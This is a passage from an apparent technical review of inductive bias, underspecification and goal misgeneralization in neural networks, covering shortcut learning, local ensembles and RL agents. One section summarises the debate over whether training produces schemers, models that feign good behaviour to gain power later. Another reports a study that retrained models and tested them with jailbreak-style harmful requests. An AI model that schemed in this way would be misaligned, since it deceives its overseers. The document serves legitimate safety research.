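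The formula fails because the error depends on where the two training points closest to the boundary happen to lie, and this dependence does not average out in a larger sample. The formula becomes accurate again with a stronger penalty. Scaling arguments suggest that, without a stronger penalty, it becomes accurate only as the number of input dimensions grows very large. Such formulas nevertheless work well on standard image datasets, and Tomasini and colleagues say the reasons are not well understood.

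A more basic limitation is that practical networks learn features, which changes their kernel. According to *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026), the clearest mechanistic account of learning biases comes from the regime where the kernel stays fixed. Outside that regime, the network's errors change the kernel while the kernel determines how the errors shrink, and the details often depend on the model.

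In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it starts to generalize to new examples. Several theories explain the delay as a transition from kernel-like learning to feature learning. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives an equation in which the small error that remains after the fit continues to reshape the kernel. *Spectral Reach* (2026) finds that networks that learn features can capture weak patterns that linear models trained on frozen features cannot. The kernel's initial spectrum may thus predict what a network learns early, but the network may still learn a pattern that starts with a low eigenvalue.

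### Shortcuts, simplicity bias and gradient starvation

A shortcut feature predicts the label well in training but not in use. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) considers linear networks trained on clustered data. The shortcut agrees with the label in most examples, and these examples form the large clusters. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), so the network learns the shortcut first.

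The shortcut also keeps a disproportionate influence after training has converged. If the cluster centers are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight along the direction of a cluster is

$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 45% of the data and another with 5%. If $\sigma^2=1$, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, a ratio of more than six to one. If $\sigma^2=0.01$, they are 0.98 and 0.83. The spread within clusters thus causes most of the imbalance.

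In the linear case this failure is structural, because weighting the clusters equally would raise the training error. Lim and colleagues saw the same bias toward large clusters in a small nonlinear network, which might have been flexible enough to avoid the trade-off. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, the shortcut features predicted the labels less well than the intended features but were more closely aligned with the top eigenfunctions.

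Networks also favor simple features when every feature predicts the label perfectly. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on datasets with one simple feature and several complex ones, each sufficient on its own. Randomizing the simple feature after training reduced the networks' score for distinguishing the classes to about 0.5, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Randomizing all the complex features instead left the score at 1.00. Networks of several architectures had ignored every feature but the simplest. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defined the effect and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

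This neglect can result from gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, under which an example's influence on the weights is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Once a quickly learned feature raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99, the example has a fiftieth of its earlier influence, which leaves little signal for learning its other features. Cross-entropy couples the principal directions of a linear model, which develop independently under squared error.

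*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with two interlocking groups of points in a plane. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other optimizers and several standard forms of regularization did not change this. The paper also proves, for two coupled features in the fixed-kernel regime, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

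The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. In the example, it restored the curved boundary. But Lim and colleagues show that a shortcut can still dominate a linear network trained with this method, so starvation cannot be the whole explanation. Ignoring weak features can also help a network avoid overfitting to them, if the dominant feature remains valid when the network is used.

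### Predictive features and available features

These accounts all distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how readily a network picks it up. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues call these properties predictivity and availability (salience in this reference) and vary them separately. Their artificial data have two hidden features, a core feature whose sign matches the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature whose sign matches it at most that often. Each input is a list of 100 numbers, and each feature is added to it along its own random direction. They make the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor.

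Hermann and colleagues trained each network on 3,200 examples, then had it classify 900 test points that covered all combinations of the two features. They measured how much more closely the network's decisions followed the shortcut than the core feature, and subtracted the same quantity for the statistically optimal classifier. The resulting shortcut bias lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 for the optimal classifier.

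When both features were 90% predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. With a large enough difference in scale, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one example network had a bias of 0.53. For a shortcut that was 85% predictive and 64 times larger than the core feature, the bias grew with network depth. Linear networks were much less biased than nonlinear ones.

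The same happened with images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied too heavily on the circle's color, even when that color was the less reliable cue. In photographs of birds, the background influenced the network more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its color made the network more accurate on birds shown against a misleading background.

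A theorem about the neural tangent kernel of two-layer networks gives a rule for this trade-off. Let $a_i$ be the scale of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. A network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 if

$$a_1\mu_1>a_2\mu_2.$$

A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu=1.28$, and one that is right 70% of the time has $\mu=0.52$. The less predictive feature has more influence once its scale is about 2.4 times larger. If both are equally predictive, the more available one always has more influence. The proof assumes tightly clustered data and replaces the exact kernel with a quadratic approximation.

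Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks have no availability bias, which seems to contradict the earlier example of lengths in feet and yards. But they measure sensitivity by comparing outputs before and after rescaling a feature, ignoring the outputs' overall size. In their linear case, rescaling only multiplies every output by the same number, so the comparison shows no difference. The features in their experiments also agreed only partly, so the data determined both linear weights, unlike in the feet and yards example.

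By analogy, if training cannot separate two goals, the model should learn the more available one. This is a conjecture, since the theorem is about classifying two clusters of points and assumes a fixed kernel.

### Weights that leave the output unchanged

Many different weight settings can make a network compute the same function. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory derives an inductive bias from this redundancy. Most of its results concern Bayesian learning, which starts from a probability distribution over weights and shifts probability toward weights that fit the data. A solution gets more total probability if many nearby weight settings fit about equally well.

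Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within a small $\epsilon$ of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the solution's local learning coefficient. If $d$ weights all affect the output independently, $\lambda=d/2$. A weight that can change without affecting the output adds nothing to $\lambda$. Solutions with low coefficients are simple in the sense that they depend on few precisely set weights.

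Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the theory to a simple solution $u$ and a more complex one $v$. After $n$ examples, the logarithm of the odds in favor of $u$ is approximately

$$n\,(\ell_v-\ell_u)+(\lambda_v-\lambda_u)\log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss per example. Suppose $v$ fits better by 0.001 per example but has a coefficient that is higher by 10. Bayesian learning then prefers the simple, less accurate solution until it has seen about 117,000 examples. If the two fit equally well, the first term is zero and the second keeps growing, so more data of the same kind strengthens the preference for the simpler solution. With a difference of 1 between the coefficients, the odds grow in proportion to $n$.

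Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that two networks with the same training performance can compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and that these differences determine how they generalize. They worry in particular about training a model on a long, detailed specification of human values. A simpler rule might satisfy the specification in most training cases, and training could produce that rule even if the intended behavior were the unique optimum.

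This concern assumes that the intended behavior is more complex than its rivals, and that gradient descent favors solutions similar to those Bayesian learning favors. The second assumption has some experimental support. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a study of small transformers that learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Training first approached a general solution with a low estimated coefficient, then moved to a more complex one that memorized the training problems, much as the formula predicts as $n$ grows. Here the simpler solution generalized. Simplicity can favor either the intended behavior or its rival, depending on which is simpler for the network.

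### The dispute over counting goals

Some AI safety researchers have used counting arguments to estimate which goals a model will learn when the training data leave several possible. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses one such argument about schemers, models that behave well in training to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a goal closely tied to what training rewards. But a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because behaving well now would serve any of them. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, and the conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer. The argument extends an older worry that most possible goals are not aligned with human intentions.

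Carlsmith does not accept this strict version, because it treats training as a random draw in which every model is equally likely. Suppose there were $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal. If each step of gradient descent could rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 extra steps would offset the difference, and large training runs have far more steps than that. He gives some weight to a weaker, "hazy" version, though he calls it unprincipled and informal: there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention unless there is a good reason to dismiss it.

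Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. About $10^{430{,}000{,}000}$ functions give the right answer to all 992, and almost all of them fail on the rest, yet such networks do generalize. Training can also produce bad solutions. Other researchers deliberately trained image classifiers that were almost perfect on the training set but no better than guessing on new images, where ordinary training reached 98.5%. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting solutions does not show which ones training will select, and they put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

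The theory supports Belrose and Pope's objection to treating all functions as equally likely. With a fixed kernel, the spectrum and the starting point determine which function training selects, no matter how many others fit the data. Singular learning theory does involve a kind of counting, but of weight settings rather than functions, and simple functions correspond to more settings. Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defended this version of the counting argument, which also predicts that networks generalize. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers some evidence for this version, finding that networks deliberately trained to generalize badly occupied a smaller estimated volume of weight space than ordinary ones.

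Counting weight settings can support a conclusion about goals only if we know how much volume each goal occupies. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord. A commenter replied that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space. The author answered that legs are probably just as rare among all possible genomes for intelligent organisms, but evolution produces them easily. Both agreed that counting provides some evidence, though the author trusts it less the further the count is from how training works.

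Belrose and Pope's examples of successful generalization mostly involve new cases of the kind seen in training, so they do not show what happens along an underdetermined direction. The networks that ignored every complex feature also generalized perfectly in distribution, and failed only when the simple feature stopped agreeing with the others.

Belrose and Pope also deny that an AI system needs a definite inner goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, and argue that evolution only had to produce a frog that behaves well in situations it is likely to meet. This answers the question about the frog's mind, but a frog that snaps at any black dot will still go hungry where the dots are not flies. Under behavioral definitions of goal misgeneralization, that is a failure whether or not the frog has an inner goal.

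Both sides also appeal to inductive bias. Belrose and Pope argue that spectral bias works against scheming, because a schemer's behavior would have to change abruptly in response to subtle signs that it could escape. However, a function that changes abruptly with the raw input may change smoothly with the features a network has learned, and the theorems about spectral bias assume a fixed kernel. Some proponents of the counting argument claim that inductive bias favors schemers because their goals can be simpler. Carlsmith notes that this may depend on whether one measures simplicity by the length of an equivalent computer program or by the number of parameters the network uses. He also expects schemers to need to do extra reasoning, and his best guess is that a direct comparison would favor non-schemers. He thinks a schemer would most likely arise if training happened to produce a suitable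 goal early and then failed to change it.

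## Retraining and perturbing models to measure what was left open

No theory of deep networks reliably predicts which of several equally good solutions a training run will reach. A developer can instead measure how much the training left open. The most direct way is to train the same system many times and compare the results. A method that needs less compute is to start with one finished model, change its parameters in directions that barely affect the training loss, and see which predictions change.

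### The retraining test

D'Amour and colleagues developed a protocol for retraining a model on the same data after changing something that should not matter, usually the random seed. They confirm that the resulting models score about equally well on fresh examples from the training distribution, then run stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal differences that the ordinary test misses. Some stress tests split the test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use inputs that differ from the training data in a known way, such as blurred photographs, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes.

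The evidence for underspecification in a stress test is the spread in scores between runs. A low average score is not evidence, because the inputs may be harder for every model. D'Amour and colleagues ask whether the spread is large compared with the spread on the ordinary test, and whether ordinary scores predict stress-test scores. If they do, the models were not equally good to begin with. The spread must also reflect systematic differences between the models, not chance.

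Two models with the same true accuracy usually get slightly different scores on a finite test set by chance, since each answers different examples correctly. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences in quality. The experiment took two sizes of BERT, an early language model from Google, and fine-tuned each (trained it further on a particular task) in 1,000 separate runs. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of its true error rate was only 0.21 points. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of its spread reflected real differences in quality between runs.

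### Genetic scores, photographs and eye scans

In the epidemic model, early case counts determine only the growth rate, so the starting value of the infectious period $D$ has the same role as a random seed. D'Amour and colleagues found that the spread of the forecasts depended heavily on the distribution they drew these starting values from. Such a spread describes the outcomes a training procedure may return but does not give their probabilities. Epidemiologists narrow the spread with outside information, such as clinical data on the course of infection and surveys of how often people meet.

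The 1,000 genetic risk scores for pressure inside the eye show that an ordinary test can reveal little about performance in a new population. The rank correlation between the scores' performance among British and non-British people was 0.135, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation. Choosing the best score on the British data is therefore only slightly better than choosing at random if the score is for use elsewhere. The score picked by a widely used program's standard rule for choosing among neighboring variants did slightly better than most on the British data, but no better than the others on the non-British data.

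D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The stress tests used strongly distorted versions of these images and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

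| Test images | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

The spread in accuracy on pixelated images was more than 20 times the spread on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict how well it handled the distortions. On ObjectNet the networks had similar accuracies, but pairs of networks gave different labels to 51% of the photographs on average, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of objects.

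More training data reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. D'Amour and colleagues also took a larger network trained on a much bigger image collection and fine-tuned it 30 times. Pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet images. Their accuracy on images with changed contrast had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, about 20 times that on ordinary images.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina, and held out all the images from one type of camera. The networks differed more in how well they separated diseased from healthy eyes on that camera than on the ordinary test. The new camera's test set was much smaller (287 images against 3,712), but a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Two of the networks gave risk estimates that matched actual disease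 rates about equally well on every familiar camera, but differed clearly in how well they matched on the new one. A clinic with that camera could not tell from the standard test which of the two networks it had.

### Retraining language models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran the best-known retraining experiment with language models, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

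When one sentence in a training pair follows from the other, the two tend to share many words, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. McCoy and colleagues tested for this shortcut using pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which share every word although neither follows from the other. The models' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models relied entirely on the shortcut, while others partly took account of who did what to whom.

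D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five BERT models, which they pretrained from different seeds and fine-tuned 20 times each. Results on the stress tests varied with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. The researchers also measured how closely the models' associations between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics. On one task, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models and was only weakly related to accuracy, so the models did not need strong stereotypes to do the task well.

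Later work retrained models that generate text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of small models and found that training mostly followed a very similar course, with a few outlier runs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that different runs assign to each next word. Early in training, the runs quickly became more alike. They then diverged and, in all but the smallest models, slowly converged again. The runs agreed least on rare words and on content words such as nouns. The result for rare words resembles the slow learning of low-variance directions in linear models, although a word's frequency is not the same as an eigenvalue.

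The largest retraining study of safety behavior is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, by Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026). They started from 1-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They gave each model about 3,200 harmful requests, worded to get around its safety training, 20 times each. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each request and compared these patterns between models.

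Two models from the same pretraining run had almost the same pattern of refusals, with a correlation of 0.984 after a correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 between two pretraining runs on the same data and 0.779 between runs on different data. Changing only the pretraining seed altered the pattern almost as much as changing both the seed and the data. The program that judged the answers missed many refusals, but models from the same run were still more alike when humans labeled the answers of four of the models.

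Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, starting weights and data order, but even this did not reproduce the pattern. The three runs still differed in tiny ways because graphics processors do not always carry out the same calculation identically. Models from these runs correlated at only 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset.

The data mattered more for the overall rate at which models failed to refuse. Differences between datasets accounted for about 49% of the variance in this rate, pretraining runs for 32%, and the order of the safety training for 19%. Someone who compared two datasets by training one model on each would have ranked them wrongly 23% of the time. Averaging over three pretraining runs would reduce the standard error of a dataset's estimated rate from 3.4 to 2.0 points.

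Models fine-tuned on the same data can also all become more harmful, but by amounts that depend on the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned five times on each of several datasets. The fine-tuned models were always more harmful than the original. The harmfulness score varied most for a model with 1 billion parameters, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

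Retraining is practical only for small models. Researchers can train 1,000 maze-running agents, but Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, with each run taking about 15,000 hours of processor time. The largest models take far more processor time, so their developers need a way to estimate from a single run how much results would vary across runs.

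### Estimating the spread from one model

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, proposed such an estimate. Training ends at parameters $\theta^*$ near a minimum of the loss, where the slope is close to zero. For a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters, the loss is then approximately

$$L(\theta^*+\Delta)\approx L(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta,$$

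where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It has perpendicular eigenvectors $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_p$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_p$, listed from largest to smallest in absolute value. Moving a distance $t$ along $\xi_j$ changes the loss by $\tfrac12\lambda_j t^2$. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 if the eigenvalue is 10, but by only 0.000005 if it is 0.001.

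The training data therefore fix the parameters firmly along steep directions and hardly at all along flat ones, as Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) explain in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*. They note that a classification network usually has about one fewer steep direction than it has classes. A network that sorts images into ten classes would have about nine, and nearly all its other directions would be flat.

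Madras and colleagues treat the first $m$ directions as steep and the rest as flat. Random changes along the flat directions produce a local ensemble, a family of models close to the trained one with almost the same training loss. How much do these models disagree about a new input $x'$? Let $g=\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta^*)$ be the gradient that also appears in the neural tangent kernel. A small change $\Delta$ alters the prediction by about $g\cdot\Delta$. If $U_m$ is the matrix whose columns are the flat eigenvectors, the local-ensemble score is

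$$\mathcal{E}_m(x')=\lVert U_m^\top g\rVert,$$

the length of the part of the gradient that lies in the flat directions.

This length is proportional to the spread of the predictions. To see why, take a random vector with mean zero and covariance $\epsilon I$, and keep only its part in the flat directions. The result is a random change $\Delta$ with covariance $\epsilon\,U_mU_m^\top$, and so

$$\mathrm{Var}(g\cdot\Delta)=\epsilon\,g^\top U_mU_m^\top g=\epsilon\,\mathcal{E}_m(x')^2.$$

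The standard deviation of the predictions is therefore $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ times the score. This result is exact for the linear approximation $g\cdot\Delta$, but for a real network it holds only approximately and only for small changes.

In a linear model, the Hessian of half the mean squared error is the covariance matrix $C$, so the flat directions are the low-variance directions of the data. The gradient $g$ is the input itself. If two features are equal in every training example, the flat direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and the score is 0 for the input $(1,1)$ and $\sqrt2$ for $(1,-1)$. The three perfect fits to such data described earlier likewise agreed on the first input and disagreed on the second.

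The score also doesn't count parameter changes that don't affect behavior, such as doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, because the gradient has no component in those directions.

To test the score, Madras and colleagues trained 20 small networks from different seeds on each of four datasets, then compared each test input's score with the actual spread of the 20 predictions. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both house prices and the age of abalone, and 0.50 for the progression of diabetes, where the data were noisier. *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.86 using 20 models run on simulated quantum computers in place of the neural networks.

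### The cutoff, the cost and distant solutions

The score depends on the cutoff $m$. If $m$ is too small, the score counts directions that the data did determine, which causes false alarms. If $m$ is too large, the score leaves out some directions that the data left open and may miss inputs on which equally good models disagree. Kempkes and colleagues recommend placing the cutoff at a clear gap between large and small eigenvalues, but there is no such gap when the eigenvalues decline gradually. In one of their experiments, the gap came after the sixth eigenvalue.

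Madras and colleagues isolate the flat part of a gradient without computing all the flat directions, which would be infeasible for a large network. They compute the $m$ steepest directions and subtract the gradient's components along them. Their algorithm doesn't need to write out the Hessian, and it can reuse the steep directions for every new input. The main drawback is the memory required, because each direction contains one number per parameter. For a network with 1.37 million parameters, they used 3,000 directions, which take up about 16 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The same number of directions for a model with 1 billion parameters would need 12 terabytes. Fewer may be enough for some purposes, and ten sufficed in an experiment that used the score to choose which images of digits and clothing to label next.

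Madras and colleagues also tested whether the score can detect inputs that separate two features that were inseparable in training. They added features to tables of numerical data, making each an exact combination of existing features during training but breaking this relation in some test cases. The score identified those cases better than several measures of distance from the known data.

The results were much less consistent for photographs of faces. In one task, the network learned to recognize men from photographs in which all the men and none of the women wore glasses. Three other tasks used different pairs of attributes. The score should be higher for photographs that break the pattern, but the chance that it ranked such a photograph above an ordinary one ranged from 36% to 58% across the four tasks, where guessing gives 50%. A version of the score based on the loss reached 77% on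 the glasses task but fell below 50% on two others.

These networks gave the wrong answer for 90% to 98% of the photographs that broke the pattern, so they had almost entirely learned the accessory instead of the intended attribute. If nearby networks had also learned the accessory, their predictions would agree, and a low score would correctly measure local spread, but the developer would still get no warning. Madras and colleagues consider a different explanation, that some of the networks were not close enough to a minimum for the method to work well.

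A local ensemble also cannot contain solutions that are far away. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) measures the loss along the straight path in parameter space between pairs of fine-tuned language models. The loss stayed low along the whole path when the two models generalized in the same way, but usually rose to form a barrier when they generalized differently. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), sorting McCoy's 100 models by these barriers gives essentially the same groups as sorting them by whether they relied on shared words. Small changes to a model that relies on shared words are therefore unlikely to produce one that does not, although retraining with a new seed can. Madras and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their method cannot fully replace retraining.

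### Feature strength

Retraining and local ensembles measure disagreement between models, but they don't predict which of two inseparable features a model will use. Feature strength, a measure introduced in 2026, is meant to predict this for text classifiers. In one experiment, a language model learned to separate two classes from a training set that contained only Spanish code and English prose, so it could rely on either the language or the presence of code. When given Spanish prose and English code after training, it classified them by language.

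The experimenters ran such contests between 37 features, among them capital letters, emotional tone and lying, on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They tested 663 pairs and trained on each pair in both possible combinations. For features A and B, they measured the margin $D_{AB}$, the logarithm of the odds that the model classified by A instead of B, averaged over passages where the two conflict. The margins approximately followed a simple rule:

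$$D_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B,$$

where each feature has a single strength $s$. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. If A has strength 8 and B has strength 3, the odds in favor of A are about 150 to 1. Strengths fitted to all the other pairs correctly predicted the winner of a new pair 92% of the time.

The rule has a simple explanation for linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a language model's activations. Measure activations from their overall average, and let feature A add the vector $v_A$ when present and subtract it when absent, with $v_B$ doing the same for feature B. The average activations of the two training classes are then $v_A+v_B$ and $-(v_A+v_B)$, and a simple probe points along $v_A+v_B$. On a passage with A but not B, its output is

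$$(v_A+v_B)\cdot(v_A-v_B)=\lVert v_A\rVert^2-\lVert v_B\rVert^2.$$

The model relies more on the feature that moves the activations further, and that reliance grows with the square of the distance. The feature recorded in feet instead of yards had the same kind of advantage in the linear model.

Fine-tuning followed the size of the activation differences less closely. The feature rankings from fine-tuning and from probes had a rank correlation of 0.63. A feature's strength, like its salience, therefore depends on the training method as well as on the text. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest features under both methods. If a developer trained a lie detector on examples in which every lie was also written in an emotional tone, it would probably detect the tone.

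A single number for each feature's strength does not fully explain which feature a model learns. For some pairs, the result depended on how the features were combined in training. A model trained on confident, happy passages against hesitant, sad ones learned mood, but one trained on confident, sad passages against hesitant, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, changing the seed sometimes changed which one the model learned, and in about 40% of runs it learned neither. These findings are exploratory. AI tools carried out most of the work, and the person who directed them thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

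### When every run agrees

Disagreement between equally good models shows that the data left something open, but models can also agree on questions the data did not settle. The agents in the coin game made the same mistake under different seeds because they shared an inductive bias. Linear models that all start from zero agree because of that shared starting point.

McCoy's 100 models may have shown this even on the ordinary test, where all 100 gave the wrong answer to the same 526 of 9,815 examples. Some of the official answers are probably mistaken, and some examples require arithmetic or knowledge of the world. But in others, the two sentences share many words but one doesn't follow from the other, which suggests that even the better models partly relied on the shortcut.

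Runs that start from the same pretrained model share whatever it learned. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two sets of instructions, with three seeds per combination. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instructions. On a measure of grouping that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base scored 0.10 and grouping by instructions scored 0.03, so neither grouping was tight. The bases differed in architecture and data, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

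The experiment by Chang and colleagues shows that such agreement can mislead. A developer who repeated only the safety training would have found that the patterns of refusals correlated at 0.984, and might have concluded that the data determined them. Repeating the pretraining on the same data reduced the correlation to 0.811.

Changing more than the seed gives a better check. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, also varied the type of network in a study of hospital records. A developer can also search for a model that behaves differently, either by starting from other weights or by briefly training toward the alternative behavior, and then confirm that its in-distribution score is still as good. One such model is enough to show that the data left the behavior open, even if models trained from many seeds behaved alike. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the data settled the behavior,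 because the search may have missed it.

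## Reinforcement-learning agents trained on ambiguous goals

Retraining reveals what the data left undetermined only where the runs happen to disagree. Experiments with game-playing agents avoid this problem because the experimenters create the ambiguity. They choose two goals, such as reaching a coin and reaching the right-hand end of a level, and design the training levels so that pursuing either goal earns the same reward. After training, they change the levels so that the two goals require different actions, and observe which goal the agent pursues. The reward is correct throughout, so a skilled agent that pursues the wrong goal is an example of goal misgeneralization rather than of a badly specified reward.

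Most of these experiments use or imitate Procgen, a set of simple video games in which a program generates new levels at random. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. They consider this variety a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because an agent that had only memorized routes would fail on any new level. The other precondition is a proxy, a goal that is correlated with the intended one in training but diverges from it later.

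### CoinRun, mazes, and keys and chests

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

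An agent on its way to the end sometimes touches the coin by accident, so the experimenters calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that, which suggests that the coin slightly influenced them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds and found that agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

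Agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and a larger share helped further. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could move. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

In the first of two maze experiments, agents needed much more variety in training before they stopped relying on a proxy. A mouse had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training, and at test it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training and enlarged the region step by step. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often elsewhere. This may be because going to the corner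 still brought them close to the cheese.

The other maze experiment compared two visual features, color and shape. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on location. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the only route to the gem led through the line.

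In the game keys and chests, the agent collects keys and uses them up to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it received rewards.

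### An agent that follows its partner

The agent that followed its partner around colored spheres, even when the partner visited them in the wrong order, came from a project to develop agents that learn from watching others. Shah and colleagues count its behavior as a failure found "in the wild" because nobody had designed the training to produce it.

The agent earned rewards only for its own visits to the spheres, not for staying near the partner. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through a training game, so the agent also had to remember the order. But whenever the partner was present, the partner followed the correct order, so "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes" led to the same path. Training also included an extra task, predicting the partner's position, which may have made the partner more salient to the agent.

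The agent's inputs included its latest rewards and penalties, so it had enough information to notice when its partner took a wrong order. But in training, following a partner had never led to a penalty. The developers suggested training with a wider range of partners, a change similar to moving some of the coins, which helped in CoinRun.

### Color against shape

The 89% result seems to show that agents prefer color to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this apparent preference with over 1,000 agents and more than 10 million test games.

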